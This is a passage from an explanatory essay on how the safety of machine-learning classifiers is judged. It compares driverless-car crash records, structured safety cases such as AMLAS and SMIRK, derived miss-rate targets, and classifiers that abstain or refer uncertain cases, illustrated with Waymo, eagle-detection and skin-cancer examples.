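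One or two misses may still be better than the alternative, since dermatologists miss cancers too. MedicalBrief repeats a claim that DERM is 99.8% accurate at ruling out cancer and dermatologists 98.9%. At 98.9%, dermatologists who cleared the same 333 patients would miss three or four cancers. The argument from outcomes depends on such a comparison, but this one is fair only if the dermatologists' patients were as likely to have cancer as DERM's, because the cancer rate affects both percentages.

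### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Collisions are easier to count than missed cancers because the harm is immediate and US regulators require companies to report driverless car crashes. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The table shows some types of injury crash.

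| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The 93 is an estimate. Waymo starts with police records of crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer. Chance alone could hardly explain a gap of this size, even though seven is a small number. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

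These figures come from the company, though outsiders can download the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, provides an independent check. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, had 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower.

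The two analyses give almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, although their crash rates differ greatly. Per million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 6.71, about five times Teoh and colleagues' rate of 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo concentrated on the streets where its cars operate. Such choices seem to have little effect on the overall conclusion, but they do affect the estimated benefit in a particular city. In San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's figures and about 76% by Teoh and colleagues'.

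Independent confirmation is much weaker for pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues found only one reportable collision between a driverless Waymo and a pedestrian. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval ran from 97% lower to 69% higher. For cyclists, the estimated rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, with similar uncertainty. The claim that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians therefore depends mainly on the company's larger and more recent analysis.

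About half of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, which makes injuries less likely. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82% too.

Critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating it is not much of an achievement. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the streets as they are. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a car could avoid many more crashes than it does.

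Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new and have expensive sensors, while many human-driven cars are old, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this. Its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model human-driven cars, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so the age of the cars made little difference.

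Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece, discusses a report by the New York campaign group Open Plans and its partners. That report found 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo nationally and 2.15 for New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo's rate was higher for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but it had only three such crashes, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The two groups of cars also drove in different cities.

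Crash rates measure the whole car, not its image classifier alone. They also reflect the other sensors, the driving software, the remote assistants and the behaviour of everyone else on the road. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read reports on 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were mostly too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place. Supporters of the outcome view can accept this because they care about the result, not which component produced it. But a carmaker that put the same pedestrian detector in a different car could not claim Waymo's record for it.

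Rates per mile also don't show whether total injuries rise or fall. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall as Waymo expanded, with 2,896 in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. Waymo's cars are too small a share of traffic for this to count as evidence against them, but it is true that robotaxis reduce injuries only if they replace human driving. On Waymo's own rates, total injury crashes fall if at least 18 of every 100 driverless miles replace human-driven miles (0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 0.18). If most passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, injuries could rise. Waymo responds that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this doesn't follow from its rates. If its cars replaced all human driving, mileage could more than quintuple before injury crashes increased, and if they replaced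 none, every extra mile would add to the total.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, distrusts summary figures for another reason. He warns in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that they can serve as publicity and understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, the IIHS president, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system could not keep track of a large expansion.

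### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and quickly crossed between it and the car ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 27 km/h, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The investigation was still open in March.

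Waymo says its car slowed to about 10 km/h before contact. The company also said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have made contact at about 23 km/h, Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. An impact at that speed would have had more than five times the energy.

The claim is physically plausible. If both brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a human who starts about 0.3 seconds later than the car would hit the girl at roughly that speed. But in the model, the human is also driving at 27 km/h when the girl appears. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of parents' cars outside a school. If so, the comparison favours Waymo, because it accounts for the car's fast reaction but not for whether the car should have been going that fast.

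The crash statistics can't settle this either, because the collision appears in them as one pedestrian injury and would have at 23 km/h too. Adkins is right that a single collision shouldn't outweigh hundreds of millions of miles, but investigating it can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the average.

### Stopping turbines for eagles

The nearest equivalent for animals is an eagle study in Wyoming, which shows how hard it is to measure rare outcomes. McClure and colleagues tested IdentiFlight at the Top of the World wind farm. They compared eagle deaths before and after the system began operating, using a nearby wind farm without it as a control. According to The Peregrine Fund's *Research shows IdentiFlight camera technology greatly reduces wind turbine eagle fatalities*, the team came from the Fund itself (a bird-conservation organisation), a consultancy and the US Geological Survey.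 Their 2021 result was an 82% reduction in deaths, as reported in Electrek's *This AI optical technology cuts wind turbine eagle deaths by 82%*.

As an invented example of this design, suppose that eagle deaths at the wind farm with cameras fall from 10 a year to 5, while deaths at the control site, which doesn't use the system, rise from 4 to 6. If the first site had followed the same trend as the control, it would have had 10 × 6/4 = 15 deaths. The estimated reduction due to the system is therefore from 15 to 5, or 67%. If deaths at the control site had stayed at 4, the estimate would be 50%, so two deaths there change it by 17 percentage points.

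Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, rejected the 2021 conclusion. They argued that errors in the analysis had greatly exaggerated the size and precision of the effect. They also could not tell why the analysis had left out 7 of the 42 reported eagle deaths, which may have inflated the result further. They thought the method had obvious potential, but that testing it would take several more years of data from several sites.

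In their 2022 update, McClure and colleagues adopted several suggestions from critics, added newer data and arrived at the 85% reduction mentioned in the previous section. Huso and Dalthorp's criticism was of the 2021 paper, so it doesn't automatically apply to the update. More years of data can make the estimate for this wind farm more precise, but they can't show how well the system would work elsewhere, and a single control site does little to rule out a local change in food or weather as the cause. A real reduction in Wyoming seems likely, but the 85% figure is much less certain, and a buyer in another region should not count on it.

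### Release in stages

An outcome record exists only after deployment, so it cannot justify the first deployment. Supporters of the outcome view reply that developers can release a system in stages, starting where mistakes do little harm or where people can correct them, and expanding only while the results stay good. In the California wind-farm study described earlier, for example, IdentiFlight issued virtual orders for a year without stopping a turbine. The NHS pathway that Zaman and colleagues describe began autonomous use only after the dermatology service and the software company had worked together for two years. NICE's conditional recommendation of DERM makes further use depend on further evidence.

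Waymo's expansion shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Its first million driverless miles included two collisions serious enough for a police report (Waymo, 2023). A million miles is far too few to measure the rate of serious injuries, but enough to reveal a car that crashes every few thousand miles. By 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported in a peer-reviewed paper that its cars had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark, close to the 93% in its latest data.

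Staged release limits how many people a bad system can harm, but the first passengers and pedestrians still need some other reason to trust it. The problem returns with every update. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because each release alone has too few for firm conclusions, so its record covers a mixture of old and new versions. Updates can change a classifier substantially. DERM's newer version cleared many more harmless lesions than the old one, while IdentiFlight missed a larger share of eagles in the weeks after its 2018 update.

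Waymo itself doesn't treat its crash record as sufficient. It says the comparison with human drivers is a check after release and cannot establish what level of safety is acceptable. The company decides what level is acceptable before it releases each version, using test results and a safety case.

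## The view that a structured safety argument is needed

Supporters of the second view want an argument for a new system's safety before release, because a crash record comes too late to protect its first passengers. This argument, called a safety case, starts with a claim, such as "this car stops for people on crossings in daylight on British roads", and sets out the evidence for the claim and the assumptions behind it. The rail, nuclear and air-traffic control industries have relied on safety cases for decades. The leading advocates of using them for machine learning are safety researchers at the University of York and the engineers who write standards for carmakers.

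They object that a test score means little by itself. It can hide a weakness, as with the detector described earlier that did well overall but badly at night. The test pictures may also differ from the conditions in which the system will be used. They may have been taken in sunshine, while the car will drive in fog, or show most people at ten metres, although the car needs to recognise them at fifty. Paterson and colleagues, of the York group, therefore distinguish safety from performance. A claim about safety makes sense only for a particular system, environment and set of hazards. The Tempe crash fits this view, since much of the danger lay outside the detector.

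### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers using the York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), build a safety case for a component during its development. They draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. Each level splits a claim into smaller ones, and every branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Notes at the side record the assumptions and operating conditions.

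| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, the component and the environment; the safety requirements that the component has to meet |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; evidence that they capture the requirements from stage 1 |
| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them; checks against the requirements |
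| 4. Learning | The trained model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development; a justification of that data |
| 6. Deployment | A list of assumptions about hardware and surroundings; an integration test plan and its results; a way of noticing when an assumption fails |

Each stage also adds a piece of argument to the safety case, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage.

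Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with the stop sign detector described earlier. The requirement to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres belongs to stage 1. To set such a figure, a team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. It then works out how many signs the car will pass in that distance and how many frames the car will capture of each.

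In stage 2, the team translates this into terms that suit a model. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The model has to reach it in four levels of rain and of fog, with glare from several angles, and with signs that are damaged or half hidden. This is the weakest step in the example, because the combined score can stay above 0.90 while misses rise if false alarms fall. The team would therefore have to show that a model scoring at least 0.90 meets each of the original requirements. Paterson and colleagues say this proof is needed but don't work through it.

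The later stages are more concrete. The example's images come from Germany but the car is meant for Britain, so the team removes signs that Britain doesn't use. It finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Several candidate models pass the internal tests, and the team chooses between them by weighing missed signs against detections of signs that aren't there. For verification, it deliberately collects hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. It can add mathematical proofs that small changes to an image won't change the model's output, though these don't yet work for many large networks. Finally, the car's computer may need a compressed network that stores its parameters less precisely, so the team repeats the tests on that version.

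### From a pedestrian crossing to the training data

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) applied an early form of this method to real data in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. The hazard is that a self-driving car fails to stop for somebody on a crossing. The car drives on British roads in daylight and varying weather, with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. To keep the example manageable, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people step into the road only at crossings.

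| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Detector: performance | From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it; miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames; place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position |
| Detector: robustness | Perform as required in every situation within the operating conditions, and despite defined component failures |
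| Data: relevant | Road scenes from a driver's viewpoint, with British types of crossing and pedestrian and a comparable camera |
| Data: complete | Enough variety in surroundings, people, distances, partly hidden figures and the effects of worn or faulty equipment |
| Data: accurate | A label for every pedestrian; a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |
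| Data: balanced | Comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature |

The links between the levels explain details that would otherwise look arbitrary. A labeller's box must contain the whole body because, if it left out an outstretched arm, a detector could seem to place the person within 50 centimetres when it had not. The 10% limit stops labellers from satisfying that rule with enormous boxes, which would make the car treat empty road as occupied.

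Writing down the reasoning also lets a reader check it. Gauerhof and colleagues choose 50 metres because, they say, a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 20 km/h every second needs about that distance to stop. It would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it would need only 25 metres. The mistake is on the safe side because the other 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds at full speed to detect the person and decide to brake, although the paper doesn't justify the figure that way.

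Gauerhof and colleagues then compared the requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It included children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, nobody running or carrying an umbrella, and no fog. It lacked variety in skin colour, and some British types of crossing were missing. Most pedestrians were very close to the car, so the data could not support a requirement involving a distance of 50 metres. The researchers concluded that the collection was not good enough, as they had expected. A developer who looked only at test scores might not have noticed these gaps, because test pictures from the same collection would have had them too.

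The detector they trained on these videos also did badly. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of settings from strict to lenient, was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels high, 8% for unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels, and 47% for unobstructed people between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures don't translate directly into "1 in 5 frames", which the team had no means of testing. But assuming the camera's view is 50 degrees wide, an adult 1.7 metres tall would be about 47 pixels high at 50 metres, so the people the requirement covers would be smaller than anyone included in the results.

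### Deriving a miss rate from a safety target

The 1 in 5 figure has a weaker basis than the others. Gauerhof and colleagues explain that the car's computer may miss objects in some frames and that later software ignores changes lasting a single frame. They don't calculate how often a car that met the requirement would fail to stop. Pai (2025) criticises this kind of gap in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* and proposes a way to close it.

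In Pai's aviation example, a system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warns the crew if they are approaching a prohibited area. The pilots are also looking out, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure. US aviation guidance allows such failures a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai adapts an earlier safety analysis that divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The sign detector is allowed a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 each time the aircraft taxis.

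The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so the warning fails if the detector misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If misses are independent, then

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 1 in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, at which the formula gives about 1 in 20,000. A detector that misses one picture in ten could therefore be good enough. One that missed 1 in 5, as the crossing example allows, would fail about once in 250 times, so developers can't simply borrow a figure from another system.

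Pai also calculates how many test images would be needed to measure the miss rate. A standard statistical bound gives

number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and true rates and δ limits the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The answer is 26,393 independent images.

As with a car's camera, the assumption of independence is doubtful because errors tend to persist from frame to frame. Suppose that low sun blinds the detector in one approach out of 100, and it misses the sign in all 12 images. In the other 99 approaches it misses 9.1% of images, so its overall miss rate is still 10% and it meets the requirement for single images. But the warning fails in at least one approach out of 100, which is 50 times as often as the target allows.

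Pai accepts that the frames aren't independent and assumes independence only to set requirements. Testers must check the finished system on realistic sequences against every requirement, including the original 1 in 5,000. Without the 1 in 5,000 check, the detector blinded by the sun would pass. That check requires about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. Pai has not yet included false detections and says the requirements are too optimistic as a result.

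### If a person can still see it

A team also needs to decide how much fog, blur or frost a classifier must cope with. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human vision. If a change to a picture doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the classifier's.

About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether there was a car in them. The experiment used eight kinds of change to the pictures, including frost, blur and altered brightness, chosen with the help of a checklist of hazards for computer vision. A scale from 0 to 1 measured how much each change degraded the picture to the human eye. With frost, people stayed as accurate as on the originals up to 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. These limits set two requirements for the classifier. It must be as accurate as on unaltered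 pictures up to the first limit, and it must keep giving the same answers up to the second. The second requirement can be checked without correct labels, since it only compares the classifier's answers with one another.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but even a small drop in accuracy was enough to fail. ResNet50, a widely used network, failed when its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.1% with frost. The largest drop was eight percentage points, for a different network on low-contrast pictures. The test is also stricter for classifiers than for people. The human limit is the point at which a decline becomes statistically clear, so smaller declines aren't detected, whereas a classifier has to be shown not to have declined at all.

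The requirement is most useful for catching a detector that fails in conditions people handle easily. It gives no protection when people also see badly, such as on an unlit road at night, where a car's other sensors ought to help. The limits also apply only to similar pictures and the same task, so limits for recognising cars in web photographs would not carry over to pedestrians or moles.

### The car standards and the SMIRK safety case

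ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning in this sense, if the camera works and the code runs as intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situations in which it operates. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

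Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) summarise the process in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A team identifies risks and their consequences, then looks for the conditions, such as low sun, that trigger each unacceptable risk. It tests the system in known dangerous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones and adds any it finds to the list. If too much risk remains at any point, the team changes the function and repeats the process. The last and hardest step is estimating how likely the car is to meet a dangerous scenario that nobody has thought of.

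ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, control data quality throughout development, test the component, and monitor it in use. They must also present an assurance argument that connects the evidence. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor AMLAS sets a universal miss rate for pedestrian detectors. Borg and colleagues say that under such standards the company has to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

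Few outsiders see how a company builds a safety case, so Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an open-source system with a safety case anyone could read. SMIRK performs emergency braking for pedestrians in a simulator. It detects them with a version of YOLO, a popular network that finds and labels objects in one pass, and a separate monitor checks for unfamiliar input. The team followed the AMLAS method and produced all 34 of the documents, data sets and other items it requires. The safety case was large even though it covered only very narrow operating conditions.

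The team also found problems that a flow chart of the method would not show. Simulated pictures were a particularly poor source of examples without pedestrians, presumably because a simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled and so omits many found on a real street. Measures of detector performance were unintuitive enough that the team needed training in them. The formula for choosing the best candidate model included decisions about which errors matter more, so everyone on the project had to agree on it.

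SMIRK's safety case supports a claim about a simulated car in simulated conditions. It is good evidence that a small team can carry out the whole method, but it can't show that the same detector would be safe on a road.

### A safety case for a skin classifier

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, already covers much of this. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm is, reduce the risk, judge the remaining risk, and keep collecting information after release. The NHS also requires makers of health software to write a clinical safety case, and Paterson and colleagues mention NHS guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare.

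A safety case for a classifier like DERM would start from the main hazard to the patient, which is that someone with cancer goes home without treatment. This could happen because the classifier gives a wrong label, but also because a nurse photographs the wrong mole or the software attaches a result to the wrong patient. Testing the classifier on stored images would not reveal the last two errors. The safety case would also specify the operating conditions, including the lens, the phone, the types of lesion and the patients for whom the system is suitable. Switching from dermoscopic images to ordinary smartphone photographs would change those conditions, so part of the argument would have to be made again.

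The next step is to set a target. Suppose, for illustration, that a clinic accepts one missed cancer per 1,000 urgent referrals. With 60 cancers among those referrals, the classifier must find at least 59, a sensitivity of 98.3%. The aircraft system could tolerate a 10% miss rate because it had 12 chances to see each sign. A skin classifier has one photograph or a few very similar ones, so its sensitivity on a single answer must be close to the full target.

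To be 95% confident of meeting that target, a tester needs about 180 confirmed cancers with no misses, or about 285 with one miss. A large hospital service could collect these, but the argument also has to hold for each important group of patients, and 180 melanomas on dark skin would be very hard to find. The safety case would therefore include NICE's condition that people with black or brown skin receive an additional review as a risk control to compensate for the limited evidence.

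The four data requirements also apply to melanoma diagnosis. Accuracy is the hardest to meet, because most harmless moles never reach a pathologist. The second requirement of Hu and colleagues could help. Dermatologists could establish how much blur or poor lighting they can tolerate before their diagnoses change, and developers could then check that the classifier's answers stay the same within those limits, even on moles nobody has biopsied. This would test consistency but not accuracy, since a classifier can be consistently wrong.

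ISO 14971 also ranks risk controls, with safer design first, then protective measures, then information for users. The written advice that DERM's discharged patients receive is in the last group. It may bring some people with missed cancers back to a doctor, but the safety case could count this as a reduction in risk only with evidence of how many return.

The medical applications of AMLAS that Paterson and colleagues describe concern diseases other than melanoma. One is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The difficult part was defining an unsafe treatment, which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do together. Another system helps to diagnose prostate cancer from tissue. During its deployment, a hazard emerged that the designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly classify a sample as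 cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue on its map, which would still count as a correct diagnosis. The discovery led the team to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

### When a tidy argument misleads

A long, orderly document can make a system look safer than it is. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the crucial danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. They set out to document the aircraft's safety when they should have looked for reasons to doubt it.

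The same thing can happen on a small scale in careful work. Gauerhof and colleagues require training images from a camera like the car's own, because lenses differ in distortion and colour errors. The requirement is sound, but they count it as met because the resolution is compatible and the mounting position is similar, which doesn't address the differences between lenses. Later in the paper, they mention that the videos came from consumer cameras rather than the kind normally used on self-driving cars.

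One reply is to argue separately for the weak points. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues identify six places where a safety case needs extra support: the assumptions about operating conditions, the performance targets, the training process, the training data, the test data, and the step from the test results to the claim. They consider an ordinary test set weak support for that last step because it may share the training data's biases, contain too few rare cases, or give a good overall score to a detector with a systematic fault.

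Their experiment shows how to look for such a fault. They trained a network to recognise pedestrians and identified parts of it that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in pictures from Munich. These parts were active for 80% to 85% of people in the original pictures, but for only 5% to 25% once the legs were hidden. This gives testers a specific reason to collect more pictures of people hidden from the waist down, which a count of misses might not have done. It doesn't prove that the detector misses people behind parked cars, and in one published example it still found a woman whose legs were covered.

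Some researchers also put numbers on their doubts. Pai cites work based on subjective logic, a method of calculation that separates uncertainty about a claim from belief that it is false. Putting numbers on doubts can show how small ones add up. If an argument depends on six claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. But experts usually have to estimate the 95% themselves, so the calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. It is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for certifying the whole argument.

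A critic with no stake in the outcome is better protection. AMLAS requires a team to keep verification separate from development, and to collect verification data intended to make the model fail. Outsiders can check more if they can read the whole argument, which is the main advantage of publishing SMIRK's safety case. Independent readers can also miss things, and one from the same industry may share the developers' assumptions.

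How much safer AMLAS makes a product is still uncertain. Paterson and colleagues say that existing studies provide some evidence that people can apply it in several industries, and that more case studies are under way. These studies don't compare injuries or missed cancers with and without a safety case. Supporters of the outcome view can fairly point out that AMLAS has little evidence of this kind so far, even though it requires evidence for every claim.

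## The view that the classifier must be able to refuse

A safety case covers the situations its writers thought of, but a classifier that must label every image will also label images of situations they didn't foresee. Supporters of the third view want the classifier to be able to withhold an answer. Many are dependability engineers, who build trains, aircraft and other critical systems from parts that sometimes fail, and they regard a classifier as another such part. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues argue in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that developers can reduce wrong labels but never eliminate them, so they should design the rest of the system to cope with them.

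The argument for letting a classifier refuse is that a missing label is easier to handle safely than a wrong one. The car or the clinic will act on a wrong label because it looks like a right one, whereas a missing label is obvious and engineers can decide beforehand what the system should do then. A classifier that withholds labels it would have got wrong can therefore make a system safer, even if it gets no more images right. Surgeons and pilots make mistakes too, and people trust them partly because they ask for help when they are unsure.

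### Adding a referral to the cost matrix

The clinic's cost matrix can include a third option, referral. In this version, flagging a lesion means booking a biopsy straight away, and referring it means asking a dermatologist to look first. A referral costs 0.3 whatever the lesion turns out to be. The 0.3 is invented, like the 20 for a miss.

| | Flag | Clear | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0 | 20 | 0.3 |
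| No cancer | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

As before, p is the probability that the lesion is cancer, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. Write R for the cost of a referral. Clearing has an expected cost of p × M, so it beats referring when

p × M < R, or p < R / M = 0.3 / 20 = 1.5%.

Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, so it beats referring when

(1 − p) × F < R, or p > 1 − R / F = 1 − 0.3 / 1 = 70%.

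The clinic should clear lesions with a chance of cancer below 1.5%, flag those above 70% and refer everything in between. When it could only clear or flag, it cleared a lesion with a 4% chance of cancer, for an expected loss of 0.80, and flagged one with a 6% chance, for an expected loss of 0.94. Referring either lesion reduces the loss to 0.3.

This is a version of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual version, in which every error has the same penalty. If that penalty is 1, the penalty for refusing must be below 0.5 for refusal to be worthwhile, because choosing the likelier of two classes is wrong at most half the time. In the clinic, the hardest lesion to decide on has a 1 in 21 chance of being cancer, and both answers then have an expected penalty of about 0.95. If the penalty for a referral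 were higher than that, the clinic should never refer anybody.

The 0.3 also assumes that the dermatologist is always right. If dermatologists missed one cancer in 20, a referral would cost 0.3 + p × 0.05 × 20, or 0.3 + p. The clinic should then flag lesions above 35% instead of 70%, while the lower threshold would hardly move. (DERM's pathway needs only the lower threshold, because every flag is already a referral.)

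Chow's rule works only if p is the true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using it with scores that a model has estimated from data, which in practice means nearly all scores. They prefer a method that measures the true and false alarms at each threshold and picks the threshold with the best balance of costs. This method needs labelled cases, but the scores only have to rank the lesions sensibly.

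### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of images on which a classifier gives an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A hypothetical classifier labels 900 of 1,000 lesions correctly when it has to answer every time, so its selective risk is 10%. With a confidence threshold, it answers 600 times and is wrong 12 times, which reduces its coverage to 60% and its selective risk to 2% (12/600). A higher threshold would usually lower both figures.

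Selective risk, like accuracy, counts misses and false alarms equally. If the 1,000 lesions included 60 cancers and all 12 errors were misses, the clinic would send home a fifth of its cancer patients despite a selective risk of only 2%.

To set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, a developer tests it on labelled images not used in training. If the true selective risk were 1% or more, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so 299 correct answers in a row give 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. But a developer who tries ten thresholds and keeps the best has ten chances of a lucky result. One remedy is to allow each threshold only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, which raises the requirement to 528 correct answers in a row. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, mention an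 algorithm called SGR that automates the search. It halves the range of possible thresholds at each step, so it needs only about ten tries for 1,000 images.

The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the test images. A switch from dermoscopic images to ordinary smartphone photographs would void it, and the calculation would not show this. The guaranteed risk is also an average over all answers, so the risk for one group of patients can be much higher.

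Calibrated scores provide a guarantee without a search. Joren and colleagues state that if a two-class classifier has calibrated scores and answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, its expected accuracy on the answered cases is at least 90%. This is because the answers at each confidence level have an expected accuracy of at least 90%, so all the answers together do too.

For example, if a classifier gives 200 answers at 99% confidence, 200 at 95% and 100 at 90%, then 198 + 190 + 90 = 478 of them should be correct, or 95.6%. Real classifiers are often overconfident. If this one overstated its confidence by five percentage points throughout, the guaranteed accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%.

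### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to refuse. An image can be ambiguous, like a photograph of an early melanoma that looks just like a harmless mole. More training photographs won't help if the picture doesn't contain the information that separates the two. An image can also be unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a lens is broken, a new species has moved into the area or somebody has altered the picture to deceive the classifier. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution input.

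| What the monitor examines | Reason to refuse | Mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | It is low | Ambiguous images |
| Two highest scores | They are close together | Ambiguous images |
| Entropy of all the scores | The scores are spread evenly | Ambiguous images |
| Labels from several models | The models disagree | Ambiguous images |
| Labels after small changes, such as a rotation | The label changes | Ambiguous images, sometimes unfamiliar ones |
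| Distance to the most similar training images | It is large | Unfamiliar images |
| A boundary drawn around the training data | The image falls outside | Unfamiliar images |
| A copy rebuilt by an autoencoder | The copy differs greatly from the original | Unfamiliar images |

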